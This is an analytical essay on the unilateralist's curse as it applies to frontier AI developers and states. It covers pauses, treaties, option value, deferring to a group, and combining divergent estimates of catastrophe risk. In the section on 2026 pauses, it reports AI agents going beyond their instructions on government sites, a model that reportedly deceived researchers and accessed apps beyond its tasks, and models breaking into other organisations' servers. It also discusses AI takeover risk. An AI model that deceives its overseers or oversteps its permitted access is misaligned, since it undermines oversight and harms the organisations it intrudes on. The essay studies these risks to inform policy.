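If everyone must agree, a good initiative fails 57.8 percent of the time, and a harmful one goes ahead just as often if anyone can start it. The claim of symmetry is therefore mathematically correct. But the model treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and it compares a group where everyone can act with a group where everyone can block. Frontier developers can all act, but they can't block one another.

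### One builder is enough

A developer can build an AI system alone, but one that holds back prevents the system from being built only if all the others hold back too. Suppose one of five developers decides not to build a system with a true value of −1. The chance that the other four also hold back is about 50 percent, as it was for the group of four in the earlier table. If the true value is 0, each developer is as likely to approve the system as to reject it, and the chance falls to 1 in 16.

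Among honest and competent developers, the excuse that somebody else will build it anyway, which these figures seem to support, is weakest for the most harmful systems, because the others are more likely to notice the harm. At a true value of −2, the other four all hold back 91 percent of the time. Multiplying the harm by that chance gives the average harm that one developer's restraint prevents, which is 1.8 units at −2, 0.5 at −1 and 0.1 at −0.5. Shared errors weaken the excuse further. If the developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a developer that holds back from a system worth −1 can expect the other four to do the same about 70 percent of the time.

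Real rivals also want money and status. If each of the other four values its private gain at half a unit, as in the earlier example, the chance that they all hold back from a system worth −1 drops from 50 percent to 23 percent. It drops further if they distrust each other enough to race.

Restraint can also reduce a danger without preventing it. In the sulfate example, nineteen nations achieve nothing by holding back once the twentieth acts. But each AI developer trains its own models and can lose control of them. If five developers each add a separate 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the total is about 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.8 percent if one of them stops. Stopping helps only if the risks are separate. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer builds superintelligence first, one developer's withdrawal mainly changes who builds it first.

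### Treaties that need every signature

Countries could agree that nobody may build superintelligence until all of them consent. That would move the decision from the first row of the table to the second, where a harmful project almost never goes ahead. But they would need a treaty, and if the treaty takes effect only once every state has signed, any state can block it by refusing to sign.

Suppose that five states consider a treaty forbidding an AI project with a true value of −1, and each refuses to sign if it thinks the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one refuses is 57.8 percent, the same as the chance that at least one would build without a treaty, because the same misjudgement leads a state to do either. The treaty therefore doesn't by itself protect against honest misjudgement. It helps with racing, because a state that wants to build only out of fear of its rivals can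 safely sign. Negotiations may also lead states to share evidence and correct their errors before they decide.

The drafters could let the treaty take effect with fewer signatures, so that no single state could block it. But states outside it could still build, unless its members found a way to stop them.

If a universal treaty requires every state's consent to build AI, one overly cautious state can keep the ban in place long after AI has become safe enough to be worth building. With five independent judges and a true value of +1, at least one mistaken judgment blocks building at the first vote 57.8 percent of the time. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how bad it is to wait.

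### Mistakes that people can undo

A blocked initiative can often go ahead later, but people can't undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. In the Security Council's early years, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed applications to join the United Nations, including Italy's, but Italy joined in 1955. Similarly, a developer that stops training a model for no good reason can usually start again, having lost time and money.

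When a mistake is irreversible, it can be worth waiting even if acting now looks better than never acting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more its option value. In the first worked example, humanity's chance of survival was 0.90 without more powerful AI, and AI that went well would cut the other risks from 10 percent to 5. Suppose a developer thinks the added AI risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 8 percent, and that five years of research would reveal which. Suppose also that each year without AI's protection costs a tenth of a percentage point of survival, as before. The developer's options are:

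| Choice | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0.900 |
| Build now | 0.907 |
| Wait five years, then build only if the risk is 1 percent | 0.918 |

The average risk of 4.5 percent is below the break-even of 5.3 percent, so a developer who compares only the first two rows will build. Waiting raises the chance of survival by about another percentage point because the developer won't build if the risk turns out to be 8 percent. If the five years of research reveal nothing, waiting brings no such gain, and the developer will face the same choice with less to gain from building.

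Waiting also does harm. Amodei stresses the lost benefits, although he also calls building too fast "reckless". Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay leads to about 6 million additional deaths, which restarting later can't reverse.

A one-percentage-point risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. So a year's delay that results in 6 million deaths still saves lives on average if it lowers extinction risk by more than 0.075 of a percentage point. McAleese's guess that alignment research lowers the risk by a full point a year is well above this threshold, but the alternative figure of a twentieth of a point is below it. The comparison leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for delay, and counts deaths instead of the years of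 life that Bostrom counted.

The best reason to doubt that waiting is always reversible is that a rival could use the time to build AI first and impose a lasting tyranny. But other countries could still resist the rival or catch up with it, whereas nobody could respond after extinction. A ban that no one could ever lift would also be an irreversible mistake if AI could be made safe. Such a ban seems unlikely to come about by accident, because some companies and governments will always want to lift it.

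The more serious problem is that one developer can't keep the choice open for everybody by waiting, because a rival may build anyway. Suppose a less careful rival would add an average risk of 9 percent, leaving humanity's chance of survival at about 86 percent, and that a developer could prevent the rival from ever building by building first. Waiting is then better than building now only if the rival has less than about a 20 percent chance of building during those five years. Humanity would be better off if both waited, but neither can ensure that by waiting alone.

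### Who pays for each mistake

Commercial incentives favour building whether or not it is the right decision. A developer that wrongly holds back loses sales, staff and perhaps its lead, while most of the safety benefit it hoped for would have gone to other people. If it wrongly builds instead, it collects revenue until something goes wrong, and then shares the harm with 8 billion others.

A delay harms other people as well as the companies. Someone who dies of cancer in 2035 because AI companies slowed down in 2027 had no more say in that decision than a farmer in a country with no AI industry had in the decision to build. A cautious developer therefore can't claim that its choice imposes nothing on anyone.

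Acting alone and holding back alone still differ in two ways. First, no one can accept the risk of superintelligence only for themselves, whereas a patient willing to take a greater risk for a cure can volunteer for an experimental drug without endangering anyone else. Second, people who suffer from a delay can argue and vote to end it while it lasts, but a catastrophe would leave the people it kills no chance to have the decision reconsidered.

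### The pauses and promises of 2026

The commitments to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 were the clearest case of holding back alone, because the company would have had to accept the disadvantage of pausing even if nobody followed. Without them, Anthropic decides whether to pause case by case, under whatever commercial pressure it faces at the time.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Anthropic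 and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories grew from 1,134 at the launch to 1,386.

The employees were asking to keep options open, and they assumed that no single company could do this alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left, wrote that the effort would work only if it was international, and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

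The many signatures from people inside the industry, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, are good evidence that companies are under real pressure to keep going. But that pressure doesn't make stopping impossible, and signing didn't commit anyone to anything. Companies also benefit if people believe that only governments can slow AI down. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

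OpenAI slowed down alone that summer, pausing some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, were still on hold in mid-August. Smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety framework. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilization (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

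OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and halted training again later that month, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. For instance, they had reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again in future. OpenAI later said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

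A few days after the halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Users had expected it to work much better without human help, but that improvement would also make such behaviour dangerous.

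Shelving a nearly finished product is a sacrifice, but a limited one. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, so it still had new models to sell. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risks of training and testing a model, and the Hugging Face hack happened during testing.

Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident or specific concern prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That makes it the year's clearest case of voluntary restraint. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January so that it had time to improve alignment and the security around its models.

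Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run probably made very little difference to the pace of AI. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. For the same reason, the delay should postpone AI's benefits very little, so the objection that people will die waiting for them hardly applies.

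Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waiting periods would delay the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made a similar estimate for superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

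| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The estimates for superintelligence don't independently confirm Lifland's, since they come from the same group's model. Lifland's figures are for a waiting period that applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly weaker. Even 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

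In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison is apt if nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one, because driving more slowly toward an unseen edge only delays the fall. But it leaves out other AI developers. If every developer's models could endanger everyone, people would still be in danger from the rest after one developer stopped.

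### Whether restraint spread

Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed in principle, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff, but Siddiqui (2026) warns in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might find it hard to agree on one.

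It is much harder to show that one company's pause caused another's. OpenAI halted training in July and September after its own agents misbehaved, which explains both pauses without any influence from rivals. Anthropic also took steps to pause after the summer's incidents, but its models had broken into other organisations' systems too, so each company may have been reacting to its own incidents. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that restraint spread, because it followed OpenAI's September halt and Anthropic had no new incident to react to. Even so, Amodei attributed the delay to his company's own higher standard.

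The cases show that a company can pause unilaterally despite commercial pressure. Both companies slowed down for weeks, and OpenAI says this was costly. But the cases don't show what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year. A rival has little reason to follow a pause that will soon be over, and little to gain by exploiting one that sets the leader back a few days. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others both to race and to copy its safety practices. If he is right, a long stop by Anthropic should slow its rivals somewhat, but nobody has tried it.

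On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence, so that cautious companies wouldn't have to lead by example and fall behind. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Until someone settles those questions, a company that takes the limits more seriously than its rivals will still be holding back alone.

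There is even less evidence that restraint spreads between countries. Lifland favours an American pause partly because it would show China that the United States is serious. In the week of OpenAI's September halt, President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. The Chinese government could reasonably conclude that a pause by one American company is weak evidence of what the United States will do.

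### Stopping others by force

A state that can't persuade others to hold back may try to force them, for example by sabotaging their data centres. This is also unilateral action, because the attacker imposes its own estimate of the danger on everyone. If any of five states can attack, the one most afraid of AI decides whether an attack happens, and it may start a war the other four would rightly have avoided. Other measures are milder. Lifland wants the United States to look for ways to slow China down if negotiations fail, and Amodei wants it to maintain its export controls, which a government can lift if they prove mistaken.

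## What a single developer or state can do to correct its own judgement

A developer or state can weaken the unilateralist's curse without power over its rivals by changing how readily it acts on its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation. Under this principle, actors should become less likely to start or spoil an initiative alone, enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone in their position did the same. The aim is the right number of initiatives, so an actor who never started any would be too cautious.

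Actors can follow the principle by sharing their evidence before they decide, discounting their own estimates, or leaving the decision to the group while keeping their own opinions. They usually have to recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation, but don't always have to know who the other actors are.

### Sharing evidence and reasoning

In the earlier example of five developers, A estimated the added AI risk at 4.5 percent, just under the break-even of 5.3 percent, and went ahead. If the five had compared estimates first, A would have seen that the other four estimates were above the break-even and that the average was 8 percent. A would then have had good reason to look for a mistake in its own reasoning.

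The others can't find that mistake if A gives them only a number. A developer making a net-risk judgement would have to disclose the test results behind its estimate of AI risk, how large it thinks the other risks are, and how much it expects AI to reduce them. If it argues that someone worse would otherwise build AI, it would also have to say what it expects its rivals to do if it holds back, and how much its own work speeds them up.

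Anthropic already discloses some of this to its embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, the evaluators also report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training processes, which bears directly on the estimate of AI risk. But as he describes it, their job doesn't include checking Anthropic's claim that the world is safer with the company than without it.

Sharing evidence is most useful when one developer knows something the others don't. Suppose developer A's estimate of the risk is low because A has a new safety method. If A shows the method to the other four developers, either their estimates will fall or they will find a flaw in it, and both results are better than A deciding alone.

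Some evidence is dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish. They can't consult the world without releasing the information in dispute. Similarly, a developer that has found a much faster way to train models can't explain its fears to rivals without helping them go faster. Safety methods are easier to share, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that sharing them would also signal a wish to avoid a race. It compares this to giving the Soviet Union technology that hinders unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

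People may still disagree after they have shared everything they know. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they started with the same beliefs and all know each other's conclusions and each other's rationality. But nobody is perfectly rational, and AI developers started with different beliefs about how hard alignment is.

### Discounting one's own estimate

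A developer or state that can't consult the others can still ask how far it should trust its estimate if it is the most optimistic of the group. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead, because otherwise the initiative happens anyway. So it should assume that all the others have considered the question and decided against acting, and then ask whether its own evidence is strong enough to outweigh their judgement.

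Let V* be the initiative's true value, as before, and call an actor decisive if everyone else holds back. The actor updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(V* | decisive) = P(decisive | V*) × P(V*) / P(decisive)

Everyone else is more likely to hold back when the action's true value (V*) is low, so this calculation lowers the actor's estimate. In the paper's example, the true value and the errors in the actors' estimates both follow a standard normal distribution. Each actor knows this and knows that the others use the same strategy. A single actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if it is at least 1.

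The table converts these thresholds into estimates of AI risk, using the earlier break-even of 5.3 percent and a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The row for five developers comes from solving the same equation.

| Number of developers | Estimate needed before acting | Highest AI risk at which a developer should build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
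| 5 | 1.13 | 2.2% |

Developer A's estimate of 4.5 percent would justify building if A were the only developer, but not if there were even one other. If all five used the threshold of 1.13, the chance that somebody builds a system with a true value of −1 would fall from 57.8 percent to 8 percent. They would also miss a system worth +1 about 5 percent of the time, up from almost never.

These thresholds assume that, before anyone looked at the evidence, building AI was as likely to be good as bad. A developer that started more pessimistic would need a lower risk estimate to proceed. The developer also has to decide how many judges to count, and should include competent teams that considered building AI and declined.

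*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that if all the actors use the best strategy they can share, no single actor can improve the expected result by switching. The proof covers actors who want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. AI companies that also want to beat each other don't meet the first condition.

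*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that working out how much an actor should discount its own judgement is harder than it looks. If every actor assumes that the others have seen bad signs, they will all refrain from acting regardless of what they have seen, so their restraint is no longer evidence of what they saw. Each can then trust its own judgement again, which recreates the original problem.

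The post avoids this circularity by letting the actors randomise. Suppose 15 scientists each judge whether a risky paper would do good, each is right 75 percent of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A scientist who thinks the paper would do good should then write it with a probability of only about 15 percent. If the paper is in fact harmful, somebody writes it about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all follow their own judgement. A majority vote would approve it less than 2 percent of the time, so careful reasoning alone is a poor substitute for talking to the others.

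Most people don't manage the solitary reasoning. In a voting experiment, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) found that between 50 and 80 percent of participants made the wrong choice, depending on the feedback they got. Experience and hints didn't correct this. Participants had trouble learning from hypothetical events, such as their own vote being decisive, but not from actual ones. *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) distinguished two mistakes, failing to think through the hypothetical case and failing to see that other people's actions reflect what they know. Only a minority of participants avoided both.

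A chief executive is probably no better at reasoning about a hypothetical event than the participants were. Asking four rivals or independent experts what they think turns the hypothetical event into an actual one, which people handle much better.

### Leaving the decision to the group

An actor may remain convinced that it is right and still let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule for deciding can be very simple. In their example, the tallest person able to start the initiative decides for everyone. This ends the curse because only one person's errors matter, however many others could have acted.

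In the paper's model of a group of five, this arbitrary rule does almost as well as the discounting method, while a majority vote comes close to what an all-knowing judge would achieve. The figures below follow from the model's assumptions. The last column shows the average benefit across initiatives of every value, as a share of what the all-knowing judge would achieve.

| Strategy for five actors | Harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | Good initiative (+1) goes ahead | Share of possible benefit |
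|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 71% |
| Each acts only above 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 88% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% | 91% |

The tallest actor is no wiser than the other four, so the improvement from 53 to 71 percent comes entirely from stopping those four from acting. The rule works only because height is unrelated to optimism. Letting the leading AI company decide for everyone would be much worse, because its optimism may well have put it in the lead.

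One realistic rule that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for actors to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everybody did so. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it made it less likely that a single optimistic editor would decide for everyone whether to publish such information.

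A frontier developer has few such rules to defer to. California's SB 53 leaves the decision to the developer. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could follow both and still build a system that every other developer considered too dangerous. Stricter national laws would help within a country, but the most optimistic country could still go ahead.

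Where no suitable rule exists, actors can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI developers could likewise agree not to do a particular kind of training until they had met and voted on it. They might need a government's help, since Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging".

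If nobody will organise a vote, an actor can imagine one and go ahead only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would approve. This works if the actor predicts the others' views fairly well. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but even then the rule should restrain the most optimistic actors, provided they realise they are unusually optimistic.

A developer that asks others to judge a training run should ask whether *anyone* should build such a system with the safeguards it proposes. If Anthropic asks only about its own next run, a rival may oppose it simply because it wants to win, and approve an identical run of its own. The developer should also ask people outside the industry, since companies at the frontier are there partly because they thought building AI was worthwhile.

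A developer is an outlier if it has shown its evidence to competent people with nothing to gain and most of them still think that building would lower humanity's chance of survival. A low estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself make it an outlier, because it may disagree with the others about pandemics or nuclear war instead. Being an outlier doesn't prove the developer wrong, but it means that its own confidence is no longer a good enough reason to build.

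A company has the most reason to check with outsiders the beliefs its strategy depends on. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei has to believe good practices and moderate caution can make AI risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify the race to the top. Amodei may still be right, but many developers could believe the same about their own practices, and those who most overestimate their practices will be the most willing to build.

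### Dissenters and past progress

The best-known objection to the principle is that it would have silenced people who were right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues add in their 2013 version that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they admit that this is "embarrassing" for their argument.

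They answer that the result depends on who gets a vote. Many members of the American public would have wanted Ellsberg to publish, and they had at least as much at stake as the officials with security clearance. Under this reply, the principle no longer counts against Ellsberg's decision, but it becomes more demanding for AI companies, because the judgement of people outside the other four developers also matters.

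Ellsberg's leak also differs from building superintelligence because it gave the public evidence and left them to argue about the war. Coxon did something similar when he resigned and warned people about AI. A developer that builds a system capable of killing everyone may leave nobody alive to debate that decision, so a person can defend Ellsberg and Coxon and still think that no company should build such a system alone.

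Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations under which their argument would still hold. People may have been so deferential in the past that the unilateralist's curse usefully offset this. Or humanity may have been lucky. Luck would be an implausible explanation for centuries of successful inventions if each success were independent, but they may all be the result of one large gamble on science that happened to succeed.

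People should adopt the principle now if the past successes were luck, but if excessive deference is still common, correcting only for the curse could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post on the paper, raises the same worry, suggesting that people may already instinctively conform about as much as they should.

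At AI companies, though, conforming usually means continuing to build, so the people under social pressure are those who want to stop. They can resist that pressure without violating the principle, because an engineer who resigns doesn't decide the outcome for anyone else.

In his 2020 essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein argues that where dangerous technologies do require caution, as with weapons, the harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. He wants people who oppose an action to argue about its specific harms rather than rely on a general rule.

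The history of nuclear weapons casts some doubt on this. In 1979, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known how before then. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that exposing it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Rotblat, too, wanted to protect people when he told his colleagues about the chain reaction. Several frontier AI developers say they are building for humanity's benefit, and their disagreement with their critics is about how large the harms are.

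Hornbein's advice to argue about specific harms is still good, and a developer can follow both it and the principle. In the comments on his essay, one reader proposes that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would protect the independent judgement a group needs while limiting how far any one member can act on it. Another replies that the curse may be good only until a technology can end everything. A third objects that people in every age could have said the same.

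Earlier ages could recover from their mavericks' mistakes, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Suppose a wrong decision to go ahead is nine times as bad as a wrong decision to hold back, a ratio that is surely too low for human extinction. An actor should then be more than 90 percent sure that an initiative is good before starting it. If the actor started out thinking good and bad equally likely, and its impressions are right only 75 percent of the time, a favorable impression makes it only 75 percent sure. It should therefore never act on its own impression, even if no one else could act.

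### Armstrong's response

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the original paper's argument but doubts that it matters much in everyday life. Armstrong points out that many cities could afford to cool the planet with sulfate particles, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries have dealt with problems like pollution through long and tedious negotiations, during which they share information and compare estimates.

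Institutions can also make good use of people's errors. Armstrong describes a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug on a computer, along with signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because several later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. This holds even though many other researchers are doing the same kind of search, which might suggest caution because of the curse. Similarly, society gains from letting entrepreneurs try their ideas, even though most of those ideas are bad.

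Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. In the 1920s, for example, no government was equipped to stop the inventor of leaded petrol, so he should have been much more careful himself. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them faced a very small chance of an enormous disaster, and they defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Armstrong says future AI falls into all three categories.

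His drug example is useful for testing AI companies' reasoning. A developer may say that it can safely train a powerful model because evaluators will examine the model before release. That is a good argument if the danger comes from customers using the model, but a poor one if the model can do serious damage during training or testing, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face's servers. Governments have begun to regulate AI since Armstrong wrote, so the gap he described is smaller, but no later stage could reverse a permanent loss of control.

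### When the group is biased

A developer that defers to a biased group replaces its own error with the group's. A reader of Hornbein's essay gives the example of a population in which 90 percent follow the same guru. An action the guru favours will appear to have majority support, although it reflects only one person's judgement. If the other 10 percent follow many different gurus and independently agree that the popular guru is wrong, their agreement would be stronger evidence than the majority's support. A developer should therefore ask whether the people who agree with it reached their views independently.

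The principle can also help groups that society would prefer to see fail. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues describe mafia bosses who have formed a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. If each boss defers to the others, the cartel survives. AI companies also share an interest in being allowed to continue, and a vote among them could give a dangerous project undeserved respectability.

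This objection is much weaker as a reason to build than as a reason to hold back, because the principle lets a biased group delay AI but not force anyone to build it. A developer needs nobody's approval to refuse to train a system, since its rivals can still train one, so it can stop even when the others are too optimistic to agree. If it defers to developers who are too pessimistic, AI's benefits arrive later than they should, but it can keep presenting its evidence.

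### When others do not defer

The principle would lift the curse only if everybody followed it. Suppose that each of five developers would normally build whenever its estimate is above zero, and that some of them adopt the threshold of 1.13 instead. For a system with a true value of −1, the chance that somebody builds it is:

| Developers using the threshold | Chance that somebody builds |
|---|---|
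| 0 | 57.8% |
| 1 | 50.7% |
| 2 | 42.4% |
| 3 | 32.7% |
| 4 | 21.3% |
| 5 | 8.0% |

The first careful developer lowers the chance by about 7 percentage points, and the fifth lowers it by about 13. A developer that defers alone still helps, but its restraint achieves more when others are restrained too.

In the model, a developer should raise its own standard if its rivals don't discount their estimates. If rivals who would build at the slightest sign of benefit are holding back, they must all have seen bad signs. When four such rivals hold back, the fifth developer would need an estimate of about 3.3 before acting, compared with 1.13 if they were all being cautious. On the risk figures used earlier, even an estimate of zero AI risk wouldn't be enough to justify acting.

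The calculation changes if it matters who builds the AI, because a developer that defers may let a less careful one build it instead. But a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals needs the same corrections as its other estimates. The developer can show outsiders its safety record, ask them to compare it with its rivals' records, and assume that its own assessment is probably too favourable.

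Actors who defer to a group's decision also need some protection from those who don't. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations considering a vote on a project to change the climate. Four promise to accept the result, but the fifth wants to vote and then go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four may be right to exclude the fifth, because it would influence their decisions without giving up any freedom, and because excluding it gives it a reason to make the same promise. If AI developers did the same, a company that refused to be bound would lose its vote on other companies' projects but could still carry on with its own.

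How much a developer gives up by deferring depends heavily on what it does. A company that halts for a long time could lose its lead, but publishing a full net-risk estimate and asking independent experts to criticise it would only take some staff time and perhaps cause embarrassment. A developer can do that even if none of its rivals do, so competition is a poor excuse for not finding out whether it is the outlier.

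## Combining divergent estimates of AI risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 10 to 25 percent for Amodei, and even the lower end is well above the 5.3 percent break-even in the first worked example. These are the views of individuals who chose to publish a number, so surveys and forecasting panels are a better guide to what informed people think.

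### The latest forecasts and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 AI experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel makes new forecasts every month, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the risk that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The experts gave one estimate assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

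The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts over three anonymous rounds. Its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower, since a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. In response to one version of its main question, 1,321 people estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

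Paul Christiano, who has just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*).

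| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| MIT study's experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk |
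| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |

Only the 2023 question comes close to covering existential risk as defined here. Humanity would easily survive a $100 billion loss and would probably recover from a plague that killed one person in ten. Christiano would count a takeover in which everyone lived, but the expert panel would not.

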